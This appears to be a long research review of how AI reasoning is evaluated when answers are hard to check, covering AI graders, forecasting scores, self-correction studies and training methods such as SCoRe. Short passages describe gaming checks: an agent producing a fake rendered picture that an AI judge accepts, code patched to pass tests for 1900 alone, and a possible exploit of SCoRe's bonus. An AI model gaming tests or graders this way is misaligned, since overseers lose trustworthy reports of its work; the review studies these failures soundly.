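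The Center for AI Safety also used the freelance benchmark to test whether an AI model can replace the human graders. It built an AI judge that opens the files and inspects the work as a client would. It adjusted the judge's pass mark until the judge's overall result matched that of the human graders for four earlier models, then used the judge to grade two newer ones.

| Models | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
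|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models in almost the same order as people did but accepted two to three times as much of the newer models' work. The researchers think the judge failed because judging a project requires the skill with professional software that the agents lack. To catch the fake bathroom picture, for example, a judge has to open the 3D model and look at its geometry.

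This matters for training as well as testing, because an AI grader is an obvious source of rewards for reinforcement learning on tasks without an answer key. A grader that accepts the fake picture would reward the model for faking it. Kirgis and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful, because their AI reviewers rejected bad papers that the same model had written. But they never gave the reviewers a good paper, so they can't tell whether the reviewers could tell good papers from bad or would have rejected any paper.

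### Open methods with measurable results

AI systems do much better when someone can measure the result, even if they must find their own method. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 481*, describes FrontierML, a benchmark of 21 tasks in which an agent builds a machine-learning model for a stated purpose. The agent receives $10, $50 or $200 and decides what data and computing time to buy, what kind of network to use and how to train it. In 28% of runs, agents added newly trained parts to existing models or trained new models from scratch. The stronger agents reliably produced better models with more money.

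Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells such agents, but he is reporting other researchers' work. Unlike the agents he describes, the research agents left most of their money unspent while their papers remained below the standard. The two experiments used different tasks, so they do not isolate the cause, but the results fit the idea that a missing measure of success is a bigger obstacle than a missing method.

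On some tasks, results come only after a delay. In the card game Slay the Spire, a player makes hundreds of choices and may not learn until the end whether an early one was wise. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty. At the hardest setting, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20%, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players. In the sequel, which came out in 2026 and so is less familiar to the models, GPT-6 Astra won 35% at the hardest setting and top players won about 95%. The models can therefore make many judgements in a row under uncertainty, but the best people still win far more often at the hardest setting.

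Nobody can mark a forecast when it is made either, but anyone can score it once the outcome is known. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A single result is little evidence of skill, because events given a well-judged 70% chance should still fail to happen three times in ten. Over hundreds of questions, however, the average separates good forecasters from bad ones without anyone having to agree on how to reason about politics or markets.

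Experimenters can also measure persuasion, by asking people for their opinions before and after a conversation. But this is a weaker measure of good reasoning, since a misleading argument may change more minds than a sound one. A system that excels at persuasion has shown that it can predict how listeners will respond, but not that its conclusions are trustworthy.

### When the graders disagree

A low score on an ill-defined task can mean that the system does the work badly, or that the grades are too unreliable to show that it does the work well. Peer review, for example, can be unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. The committees would therefore often have rejected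 an AI system's papers even if they were as good as the accepted ones.

Unreliable grading can also make a poor system look better than it is. Suppose reviewers accept one in ten bad papers. A company that submits 20 of them then has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted, and it may announce only the acceptances. This is partly why Kirgis and colleagues chose graders who knew the questions thoroughly.

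Noisy grading is a poor explanation for why the agents' work was rejected. The graders were confident in their verdicts and gave specific reasons, many of which the AI reviewers had also raised. The freelance projects also had a fairly firm standard, because a professional had produced acceptable work for each one. The agents did badly in both cases, though this may be only partly because the tasks were ill-defined.

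It is less clear how well AI systems reason on a task such as advising a family on the care of an elderly parent. Two experienced advisers may recommend different things, and the family will never learn how the other choice would have turned out. If advisers agree with one another in 70% of cases and a system agrees with them in 68%, the system's 32% disagreement is not a sign of poor reasoning, because the advisers disagree with one another almost as often. OpenAI makes this kind of comparison for GDPval's automated grader, which agrees with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agree with one another.

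Experts can all agree and still be wrong, but their disagreement limits what a test can establish. If two panels differ on a quarter of their verdicts, one panel's verdicts can't show that a system gives bad advice in fewer than 1% of cases, because the panel's own inconsistency is far larger than that failure rate. Asking more panels would reduce the inconsistency, but not any bias they share.

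## Can a model correct its answer when asked to look again?

When nobody else can check a model's answer, the simplest safeguard is to ask the model to check it. People often catch their own mistakes on a second reading, so a model might too. But Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the right one the first time.

One possible reason is that checking can be easier than solving. Confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes a minute, but finding those factors from 8,633 alone takes much longer. A second look also lets the model do more work on the problem, but it may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

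### Gains that came from the answer key

The gains in several early studies depended on using an answer key to stop the reviews once the answer was right. Huang and colleagues measured the key's effect with up to two rounds of review.

| Model and test | First answer | Reviews with the key | Two reviews without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
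| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Guesswork could account for most of GPT-3.5's gain on common-sense questions. Each question has five options, so someone who learns that an answer is wrong and then guesses twice among the other four will find the right one half the time. That would raise the score from 75.8% to 87.9% without any ability to recognise or correct a mistake.

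Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 often abandoned correct answers. One problem asked how much Terry spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5. The model correctly answered $75. When asked to review the answer and find problems with it, the model wrongly identified a mistake and changed the answer. The request may have contributed to the error by implying that there was a problem to find. When Huang and colleagues tried three other wordings with GPT-4 Turbo, its mathematics score fell from 91.5% to between 88% and 91% after one review.

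Some other gains came from poor instructions for the first attempt. In one task, the model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the request for a revision made clear that it had to use all of them. With those instructions, GPT-3.5 covered 53.0% of the concepts on the first attempt and 61.1% after revising. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first request, it covered 81.8% on the first attempt, and revising lowered this to 75.1%.

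In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found the same faults in much of the research published up to May 2024. They concluded that no major study had shown models correcting themselves on general tasks, under fair conditions, with feedback they produced from prompts alone. Models could usually improve an answer when given reliable criticism, but they could not reliably produce that criticism themselves.

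The survey did find exceptions. A model asked to list politicians born in New York can check each name separately, which is easier than producing the list. A model can also easily check whether a sentence contains five required words.

### Repairs and damage

Whether a second look helps depends on three quantities. Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, r the share of wrong answers that the model repairs, and d the share of right answers that it damages. The right answers afterwards are the right ones it kept plus the wrong ones it repaired:

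new accuracy = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)r

The change in accuracy is (1 − a)r − ad, so accuracy rises only if (1 − a)r > ad, or equivalently r/d > a/(1 − a). The model therefore has to be more selective about changing its first answers when more of them are right. If half are right, the share of wrong answers it repairs, r, only has to exceed the share of right answers it damages, d. If 90% are right, r must be more than nine times d, and if 99% are right, more than 99 times.

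Suppose a model ignores its first answer and tries again, with the same chance a of success on every question. Then r = a and d = 1 − a, and the new accuracy is a² + (1 − a)a = a. The model may change many answers without changing its overall accuracy.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues measured repairs and damage for five models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026). One test was Boolean satisfiability, in which the model receives a list of conditions such as "x₁₄ or x₁₉ is true" and must set each variable to true or false so that every condition holds. A typical problem had 19 variables, so there were 524,288 possible assignments, but checking one meant going through only 40 short conditions.

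The other tests were BIG-Bench Extra Hard, which has 23 kinds of reasoning task, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which tests academic knowledge at expert level. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after review, with the points gained from repairs and lost to damage in brackets.

| Model | Satisfiability | Extra Hard, open answers | Extra Hard, multiple choice | Humanity's Last Exam |
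|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 (+32.5, −2.1) | 17.0 → 25.7 (+12.7, −4.1) | 27.8 → 26.5 (+8.5, −9.8) | 9.5 → 12.5 (+9.0, −6.0) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 (+17.9, −0) | 28.8 → 31.9 (+9.9, −6.8) | 35.0 → 34.5 (+12.8, −13.3) | 11.0 → 13.5 (+11.0, −8.5) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 (+14.5, −0.4) | 35.3 → 47.0 (+14.1, −2.4) | 39.0 → 42.8 (+7.0, −3.3) | 13.5 → 20.0 (+15.0, −8.5) |
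| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 (+22.6, −0.4) | 38.2 → 43.4 (+14.8, −9.6) | 42.0 → 47.8 (+15.5, −9.8) | 16.5 → 23.5 (+15.5, −8.5) |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 (+3.0, −0) | 80.9 → 82.3 (+1.8, −0.4) | 84.0 → 85.1 (+4.0, −2.9) | 34.2 → 35.4 (+10.6, −9.3) |

(Gemini Pro is Gemini 2.5 Pro on Humanity's Last Exam and Gemini 3 Pro on the rest.)

On the multiple-choice reasoning tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 initially got 35% of answers right. When asked to look again, it corrected about 20% of its wrong answers (r), which added 12.75 percentage points to its accuracy, but changed about 38% of its right answers to wrong ones (d), which subtracted 13.25. Its accuracy therefore fell by half a percentage point. On satisfiability, the same model corrected about 74% of its wrong answers and kept all of its right ones.

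On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude did little better than a model that simply tries again. It first answered 22 of 200 questions correctly. After reviewing its answers, it was right on only five of those 22 (23%) and on 12% of the questions it had first got wrong. Most of its correct first answers were probably guesses or close to it.

### How much of the gain is correction?

Stav and colleagues asked two other AI models to rate each of the 23 kinds of reasoning task on how easy its answers are to check and how much reasoning it requires. The average gain tended to rise with both ratings, with rank correlations (on a scale from −1 to 1) of 0.65 for ease of checking and 0.54 for reasoning. Logic puzzles about who lives in which house improved by 16.2 points, while film recommendations got worse by 4.3 points.

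The pattern is irregular. The judges rated the house puzzles as harder to check than most tasks, and the task they rated easiest to check gained only 3.1 points. For individual models, the correlation with ease of checking ranged from 0.68 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro. Averaging across models tends to make such correlations look stronger.

Differences between the requests may explain part of the improvement on these tasks. For multiple-choice questions, the first request called for a single letter, but the request for a revision allowed the model to think step by step. The requests for open questions differed in a similar way. Some of the gain may come from reasoning the model could have done the first time, especially on tasks that need a lot of it. The comparison was fairer in this respect on Humanity's Last Exam, where the model could write out its reasoning both times.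 The gain there was statistically significant for only two of the five models.

The satisfiability results have a similar weakness, since only the second request told the model to check every condition in turn. The first answers might have been better with the same instruction. But the model changed very few right answers to wrong ones, which is good evidence that it was checking, because a model that was merely trying again would have lost many of its right answers.

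### The same mistake in someone else's words

A model may fail to correct a mistake because it can't recognise it, or because it has that ability but doesn't use it. To separate these possibilities, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put identical errors in two places. In one version, the user's message contained a wrong statement, such as "1 + 1 is 3". In the other, the model's own reply began with the same statement, and the model continued from there.

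Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (success rate on errors in its own text) / (success rate on errors in the user's text)

If a model recovers from 80% of errors in the user's text but only 28% of the same errors in its own, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average across 14 open-weight, non-reasoning models was 64.5%, on errors ranging from slips in trivial questions to faulty steps in long mathematical solutions. Closed models can have a blind spot too, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%. Reasoning models had little or none, possibly because of their training.

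Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. The word doesn't identify the error or supply any knowledge, so the models must already have been able to correct many of these mistakes. Tsui also shifted the internal state of two small models towards the one they had when the error was in the user's text, which made them correct more errors in their own text. "Wait" barely moved the state in that direction, so it seems to work differently.

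However, all the test items contained an error, so the figures measure r in the formula but not d. A word that makes a model reconsider may also lead it to abandon right answers. Nobody asked the models to review their text, and they could end it after the mistake. The blind spot is therefore a failure to correct mistakes without being asked. A request for a review gives the model a new turn, which is closer to the situation where the models did well.

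Tsui's inserted errors were also easier to catch than the errors models make themselves. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to recognise the rest, or had it and not used it.

### Detecting, locating and repairing

A model correcting its answer has to detect the error and repair it, and in a long argument it may also need to locate the faulty step. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) measured detection and repair separately. Its five main models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, date from 2024 and early 2025.

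In one task, models saw a mathematics question with a chosen answer, which might be wrong, and picked which of four explanations led to that answer. When they reviewed their choices, they changed wrong ones 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they could detect errors to some extent. In another task, models read a film review and estimated the rating from 1 to 10 that its writer had given. When they reviewed these estimates, they changed wrong ones only 0.9 to 1.6 times as often as right ones.

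*LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) reports that a model's confidence helps to show which problems need more work, but is much less useful for choosing between several attempts at the same problem. A model taking a second look at its answer has to make that choice. Prolific, a company that recruits people for research studies, reports that models with high accuracy routinely approve their own errors in its MetaLoop benchmark, but it has not yet published the full paper.

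*Behavioral Metacognition Under Social Pressure* (Abtahi, Karbalaie and colleagues, 2026) compares 35 models on a benchmark called MEDLEY-BENCH. Each model answers, revises alone, then revises again after seeing other models' responses. The benchmark measures how models behave when challenged, not whether their answers are correct, so its scores can't show whether revisions fix more answers than they make worse.

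There is less evidence on whether models can locate their errors. Tsui cites Tyen and colleagues, who attribute failed self-correction to models' difficulty in finding the faulty step. An example from Huang and colleagues shows that a model can repair an answer without identifying the faulty step. Christina invites 16 friends and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, at $2 each, because a quarter of the guests won't come. GPT-3.5 first removed the absent guests and then also multiplied by 0.75, which gave $18 instead of $24. On review it reached $24, but it said its mistake had been to state that Christina needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, which was correct and came from the question.

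To test repair alone, Tao and colleagues told the models whether each explanation they chose was right or wrong. Ruling out the rejected choice and guessing among the other three would give the right answer a third of the time. DeepSeek-R1 repaired 41.3% of its wrong answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2%, slightly better than guessing. GPT-4o repaired 33.4%, while Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 repaired only about 17%. Telling the weaker models that an answer was wrong was not enough for them to find the right one. Much of their improvement came from keeping answers they had been told were right.

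These figures explain how a model can detect errors and still gain nothing from a review. Let u be the chance that it changes a wrong answer, v the chance that it changes a right one, and c the chance that changing a wrong answer makes it right. Then r = uc and d = v, and accuracy rises only if

u/v > a / ((1 − a)c)

GPT-4o started at 80% accuracy. If about a third of the wrong answers it changed became right, as in the test of repair, it had to change wrong answers at about 12 times the rate it changed right ones to break even. DeepSeek-R1 started at 95% and would have needed a ratio of about 44, more than twice the highest ratio for any model in the study.

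### Where "cannot self-correct" still holds

Tao and colleagues also compared reviewing an answer with answering again from scratch, ten times for each model, which shows whether seeing the earlier answer helps a second attempt. On the task of matching explanations, four of the five models did about equally well either way, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did two percentage points worse when it reviewed its answer. On film ratings, all five did worse after reviewing. Tao and colleagues state that no model gained significantly from a review, but their results include one exception, a gain of 1.8 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on questions about the order of events.

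People did improve in the explanation task, where the average accuracy of non-expert paid workers rose from 83% to 88%. Their film ratings also became more accurate, but they started out less accurate than every model's and ended up about as accurate as the weakest model's first ratings. The models lost accuracy on film ratings partly because the request presented the earlier rating as another person's and asked them to agree or disagree. When Tao and colleagues asked for a change only if the model found a specific error, the losses shrank but did not disappear.

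The researchers explain their results with the general principle that, without outside information, a model that rereads its own answer can't become less uncertain about the right one. The satisfiability results show that this principle doesn't always hold. The conditions in the question already determine which assignments are correct, so a model needs to do more work but doesn't need more information. The principle fits film ratings better, because a review may not reveal why its writer gave the film a seven rather than an eight.

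The general claim that models cannot self-correct is therefore false. Asking again helped all five models that Stav and colleagues tested when the question contained a test the models could carry out themselves. The claim still largely holds for judgements such as film ratings, and for multiple-choice questions where checking an option takes as much knowledge as choosing it. On questions between these extremes, some models improve and others get worse, and differences in the instructions make the size of the gains uncertain.

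Even when a second look helps, it may not be the best use of the extra computing. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate school mathematics problems for two rounds, which took nine responses per problem and gave 83.0% accuracy. Voting, which takes the most common of nine independent answers, gave 88.2%. Stav and colleagues did not make this kind of comparison, so their results can't show that reviewing an answer is better than voting.

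Newer models still had the problem in the few tests available. In the explanation task, a review lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2's from 84.2% to 83.1%. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026. Those models may correct more mistakes in their written reasoning before they answer, which would leave fewer for a later review to find.

When Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed its multiple-choice answers, it changed slightly more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. For someone who can't check the new answer, the change is a reason for caution rather than a sign of improvement.

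## Do training or outside feedback make self-correction reliable?

Asking a model to recheck its answer relies on its existing ability to review its work. Developers can try to improve on this by training the model to correct itself or by giving it feedback on its answer from another source.

### What a reward for the final answer teaches

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training rewards the model's reasoning only for reaching the correct final answer, so it rewards self-correction only indirectly. If the model makes a mistake, writes "wait", redoes the step and reaches the correct answer, the training reinforces both the mistake and the correction. An attempt that was right from the start earns the same reward.

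The DeepSeek researchers drew attention to moments when their model wrote "wait" and started again. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tested whether such moments help in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026). They trained three small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, by the same method and saved copies during training. The copies wrote more than a million solutions to mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues and sliding-block puzzles. GPT-4o then judged whether each solution changed approach, which required both a cue such as "wait" and a real change of plan.

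About 6.3% of the solutions included a change of approach, and these were usually less accurate than the others. In mathematics, the smallest model was right in 14% of solutions with a change and 33% of those without. Part of this gap exists because the model changes approach more often on hard problems. When the researchers compared attempts at the same problem, the gap shrank from 18 percentage points to about 8. On crosswords, solutions with a change were right more often (20% against 10%), but among attempts at the same clue, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

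d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the changes are a symptom of instability and not a mechanism for self-correction. The correlation doesn't establish this. A model that runs into a contradiction has a reason to change its approach, so the changes may cluster in attempts that were already failing. Those attempts might have done even worse without them. A better test would delete the change of approach and let the model carry on from the sentence before.

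The trained models also learned little. The smallest improved from 31% to 35% in mathematics and solved almost none of the sliding-block puzzles. To check larger systems, the researchers ran the same analysis on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o without training them. In the detailed results for mathematics, R1 changed its approach in about 5% of solutions and GPT-4o in 1% to 4%, mostly with lower accuracy (the main text gives lower rates). But R1 solved only about half the problems, while *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports 84% for the same model on problems from the same collection. This is weak evidence about strong reasoning models, because the set-up may have cut R1's reasoning short or rejected correct answers.

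In another experiment, the researchers ran the models again after each answer, adding a sentence that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." This outside prompt gave no information about whether the answer was right. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%.

The paper's summary links this gain to high uncertainty, but it is the gain across all the samples. The researchers measured uncertainty as entropy, −Σ p log p over the possible next tokens, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. For the most uncertain fifth of the samples, the gain was 15.4 points.

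In the test that produced the 8.4-point gain, the model corrected 23% of its wrong answers but also made 23% of its right ones wrong. Accuracy rose only because two-thirds of the first answers were wrong. At the same rates, a model that started with more than about half its answers right would get worse. The most uncertain fifth started at 20% accuracy, which partly explains its larger gain. The result also varied between models. Qwen2.5-7B gained 6.0 points in a smaller sample, while Llama 3.1-8B lost 4.2.

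### Training on corrections

A more direct method is to show a model examples of mistakes followed by corrections. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, borrowed this idea from robotics and self-driving cars. They inserted artificial errors into correct chains of reasoning and trained models to recognise and correct the errors without training them to write the errors.

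Training with artificial errors did not significantly improve performance, even on simple tasks. When a model caught one of its own errors, it often repeated the mistake in its correction. The researchers blame distribution shift, meaning that the errors in training differed from the model's own. This held even when the artificial errors covered most of the kinds the model made.

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a similar problem with real errors. They asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems and then review its answers. They trained copies of the model on different selections of the results and compared these copies with one trained using their own method, SCoRe. The last two columns below give repairs and damage as shares of all problems.

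| Training | First answer | After review | Repaired | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Examples of successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus right answers left alone | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Reward for a single answer | 61.8% | 59.4% | not given | not given |
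| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

A model trained only on successful corrections kept changing right answers. Adding examples in which right answers were left unchanged mostly taught it to change very little. The model trained on pairs got better at correcting the old mistakes in its training data but worse at correcting its own new ones.

Reinforcement learning avoids the second difficulty because the model practises on its own current mistakes. But rewarding the right answer after review is not enough to teach self-correction, because the model can also earn the reward by getting the first answer right and repeating it. In a test of this reward, the first and second answers both improved but the difference between them did not, because the model learned to repeat its first answers unchanged.

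SCoRe makes the second strategy less attractive in two stages.

1. In both stages, the model answers a question, reads an instruction that there might be an error, and answers again. A program compares each answer with the known one.
2. In the first stage, only the second answer earns a reward. A penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model, so there are still mistakes to practise on.
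3. In the second stage, both answers earn a reward, and the second also earns a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁). Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant, ideally above 1.

If α is 2, a second answer that corrects a mistake earns 1 + 2 = 3. One that keeps a right answer earns 1, one that stays wrong earns 0, and one that replaces a right answer with a wrong one earns −2. A model could in principle exploit the bonus by giving a wrong first answer and then correcting it. There was no sign of this, since first answers were right 60.0% of the time with or without the bonus.

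In one case, the trained model corrected its answer for the remainder when (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2. It first calculated 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 and wrongly gave the remainder as 1. On review, it replaced the 8 with 1, its remainder after division by 7, and got 24, which leaves the correct remainder of 3.

Kumar and colleagues report that in mathematics, reviewing its own answers lowered a model's accuracy by 11.2 points before SCoRe training and raised it by 4.4 points afterward. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. Corrections played a larger part in programming, where Gemini 1.0 Pro was trained on one set of tasks and tested on another. Its accuracy rose from 52.4% to 64.6% on review, and it repaired about twice as many programs as the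 untrained model.

Reviewing answers also helped more than generating additional ones. With 32 solutions per mathematics problem, a vote among independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while a vote among 16 answers that the model had each reviewed once raised it by 10.5 points.

These models are long out of date, and the researchers trained only one round of review, so later rounds may help less. Still, in the row for a single answer, rewarding right answers improved the first answer by more than SCoRe did, but a review then made the results worse. This shows that training can improve a model's answers without improving its reviews. It doesn't show that reasoning models learn nothing about correction, because they practise revising while they work out an answer.

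### Mistakes that models don't recover from

A reasoning model that can spot a bad line of thought may still follow it. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested four kinds of bad thought: rambling, thoughts irrelevant to the question, thoughts about a slightly different question, and thoughts that lead to a wrong answer. Models identified most of these as unhelpful when asked, but their performance fell sharply when the same thoughts appeared in their own reasoning.

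The models tended to continue an irrelevant thought. Larger models recovered from short irrelevant thoughts no better than smaller ones, and sometimes worse, even when instructed to re-evaluate their reasoning. Spotting a bad thought and recovering from one are not quite equivalent tasks, though. In early trials, Yang and colleagues noticed that models asked only to judge a thought tended to solve the question first, despite an instruction not to. Some of their skill at spotting bad thoughts may therefore have come from having an answer to compare them with.

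In long tasks, a single mistake can spoil everything after it. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) studied this in *LEAD* using two of the puzzles from Apple's experiment, Checker Jumping and the Tower of Hanoi. They gave the models the best strategy and split each puzzle into separate calls. In each call, the model received only the current position, made one move and wrote out the new position for the next call. This keeps earlier text from confusing the model, but it leaves no record that would reveal a mistake.

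In Checker Jumping, OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves, but with 12 or more checkers of each colour it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. When it made an error, it had usually chosen the right move but miscounted a long row of identical checkers while writing out the new position. So the formula pⁿ, which assumes every move is equally likely to go wrong, describes this puzzle badly.

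Voting doesn't help with such moves. If a model makes the same mistake 60% of the time, a majority of nine independent votes will be wrong 73% of the time. Voting works well in the Tower of Hanoi, where o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move in puzzles with up to 12 disks.

The paper's method, LEAD, looks further ahead when the votes disagree. It has the model generate the next eight moves from the current position and from the previous one, and discards any continuation that contradicts the moves already made. It repeats this until one candidate for the current move leads by three votes. With LEAD, o4-mini solved the puzzle with 13 checkers of each colour, which takes 195 moves, in 76% of runs. Handling each move in isolation failed with more than 11 of each colour. LEAD used about 7 million tokens per solution at 13 checkers, compared with 1.5 million for voting alone.

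LEAD uses no answer key, so it is a form of self-correction run by outside software. It is weakest when all the votes favour the same wrong move, because unanimous votes skip the extra check. With 17 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2's votes were unanimous for wrong moves so often that the researchers had to raise the votes per move from 17 to 70.

The model fails to recover because the experiment hides the earlier moves. A model that could see them might notice that a checker had disappeared. But software that summarizes a long history creates the same risk whenever the summary contains a mistake and omits the evidence against it.

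### How outside feedback changes the problem

The benefit of an outside check is clearest in programming. Suppose a model must write a function that determines whether a year is a leap year, and a programmer has supplied three tests: 2024 is a leap year, while 2023 and 1900 are not.

1. **Write.** The model writes a function that returns true if the year is divisible by 4.
2. **Run the tests.** The function passes for 2024 and 2023 but fails for 1900.
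3. **Read the failure.** The test program reports that for 1900 it expected false and got true.
4. **Revise.** The model adds a condition that the year must not be divisible by 100.
5. **Run the tests again.** All three pass, and the loop stops.

With a test report, the model no longer has to judge whether its answer is wrong, which is where unaided reviews often fail. The report gives it an input on which the function fails and the correct output for that input. Because the loop stops when every test passes, the model can't go on to break a program that works. A good set of tests therefore brings damage, in the repair and damage formula, close to zero.

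Unlike the answer keys in the early self-correction studies, tests exist in real use if someone writes them, so the gain is real, but it comes from the model and the tests together. The content of the feedback also matters. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Olausson and colleagues in which even strong models failed to repair their code when given test cases without the desired outcomes.

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) compares a perfect check of the final answer with the model's own check in a procedure called Thought-ICS. The model writes its reasoning one thought at a time. If the answer fails the check, the model names the first faulty thought. The software deletes that thought and everything after it, and the model continues from what is left. The researchers tested eight models with 3 billion to 120 billion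 weights on mathematics, science and common-sense questions.

When answers were checked against an answer key, Thought-ICS improved on ordinary written reasoning by 20–40%. Some of that gain comes from the key, which protects right answers and allows several tries at the rest. But a version that used ordinary running text gained much less with the same key. Models cut the reasoning back to a point before the first error in 60–80% of cases when it was divided into separate thoughts, compared with 30–45% for running text. A fresh continuation from such a point was two to four times as likely to succeed as one that still contained the error. These rates are approximate, because three other AI models judged where the first error was and all three agreed in only about half the cases.

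When the models checked their own answers, they flagged 68% of the wrong ones, but also a third of the right ones. After revising, they had made 10.9% of the right answers wrong and corrected only 6.2% of the wrong ones. Revising an answer only if all nine of nine checks flagged it reduced the share of right answers made wrong to 6.0%, but also reduced the share of wrong answers corrected to 3.5%.

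A safeguard made the net effect positive by restoring the first answer if the loop ended without the model approving a revised one. So for these models, finding the faulty step was less of an obstacle than knowing whether any step was wrong.

Tie and colleagues compared 11 correction methods in a benchmark called CorrectBench. Most of the outside help in it is information search, which can settle a question of fact but seldom proves an answer right. The clearest contrast is between two versions of a method called Reflexion, one with tools and one without. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, Reflexion lowered the models' average accuracy by 11.2 points without tools and raised it by 7.2 points with them.

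Most of the other comparisons are less clear. Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, and RARR, which searches for evidence, each raised accuracy on the same questions by 4.7 points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Self-Refine gained 22.1 points and RARR 18.3. Those gains are hard to interpret because only 18.6% of the first answers were right. Guessing among GPQA's usual four options would give 25%, so something other than poor reasoning probably lowered the initial score. Reflexion's accuracy may have fallen without tools mostly because the method was designed to use them.

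A better comparison counts the wrong answers a method corrects separately from the right answers it makes wrong. On three of the harder question sets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used CoVe, in which the model writes and answers its own checking questions, and corrected 40.8% of its wrong answers but made 7.5% of its right ones wrong. With RARR, which uses search, it corrected 47.1% and made 4.5% wrong. At those rates, CoVe would stop improving accuracy once about 84% of the first answers were right, and RARR would stop at about 91%. Search therefore helped, but far less than a test that can prove an answer wrong.

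### When the check falls short

The leap-year function that passed all three tests is still wrong. Years divisible by 400 are leap years, but the function returns false for 2000. None of the tests covers such a year, so the loop stops without any feedback that would prompt the model to fix the error.

Incomplete tests do more harm on hard problems. Suppose correct programs always pass, one in ten faulty programs also passes, and the model keeps writing fresh attempts until one passes. If half of its attempts are correct, about 9% of the accepted programs will be faulty. If only 5% are correct, about 66% will be. The reliability of an accepted program therefore depends on how often the model's attempts are correct as well as on the tests.

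A model can also satisfy a check without attempting the task. After the failure for 1900, it could have added a condition that excludes 1900. That function also passes all three tests, although it is wrong for 1800 and 2100. Training that rewards passing the tests rewards this patch as much as the rule about centuries.

Adding more tests that the model cannot see makes such patches less likely to pass. Extra tests don't help when the check itself is easy to fool, as with the AI judge that graded freelance projects.

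An ill-defined task may have no test to run. Reviewers can still comment, but their comments don't settle whether the work is good or how to fix it, and the agents that wrote research papers mostly responded to such comments with caveats. For example, a model can revise its plan for an elderly parent's care whenever someone objects, but the objection shows only that one person disagrees, and the revised plan may be worse.

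## Can AI systems understand things in ways humans do not?

When people can't check an answer, they often ask whether the person who gave it understands the subject. A mechanic who understands engines can deal with a fault that isn't in the manual. If an AI system understood its subject, we would have a reason to trust it on unfamiliar cases too, even if its understanding were nothing like a person's.

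### Two accounts of understanding

Experts disagree about whether this is possible. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) cites a survey that asked 480 researchers in language processing whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. Of those surveyed, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed.

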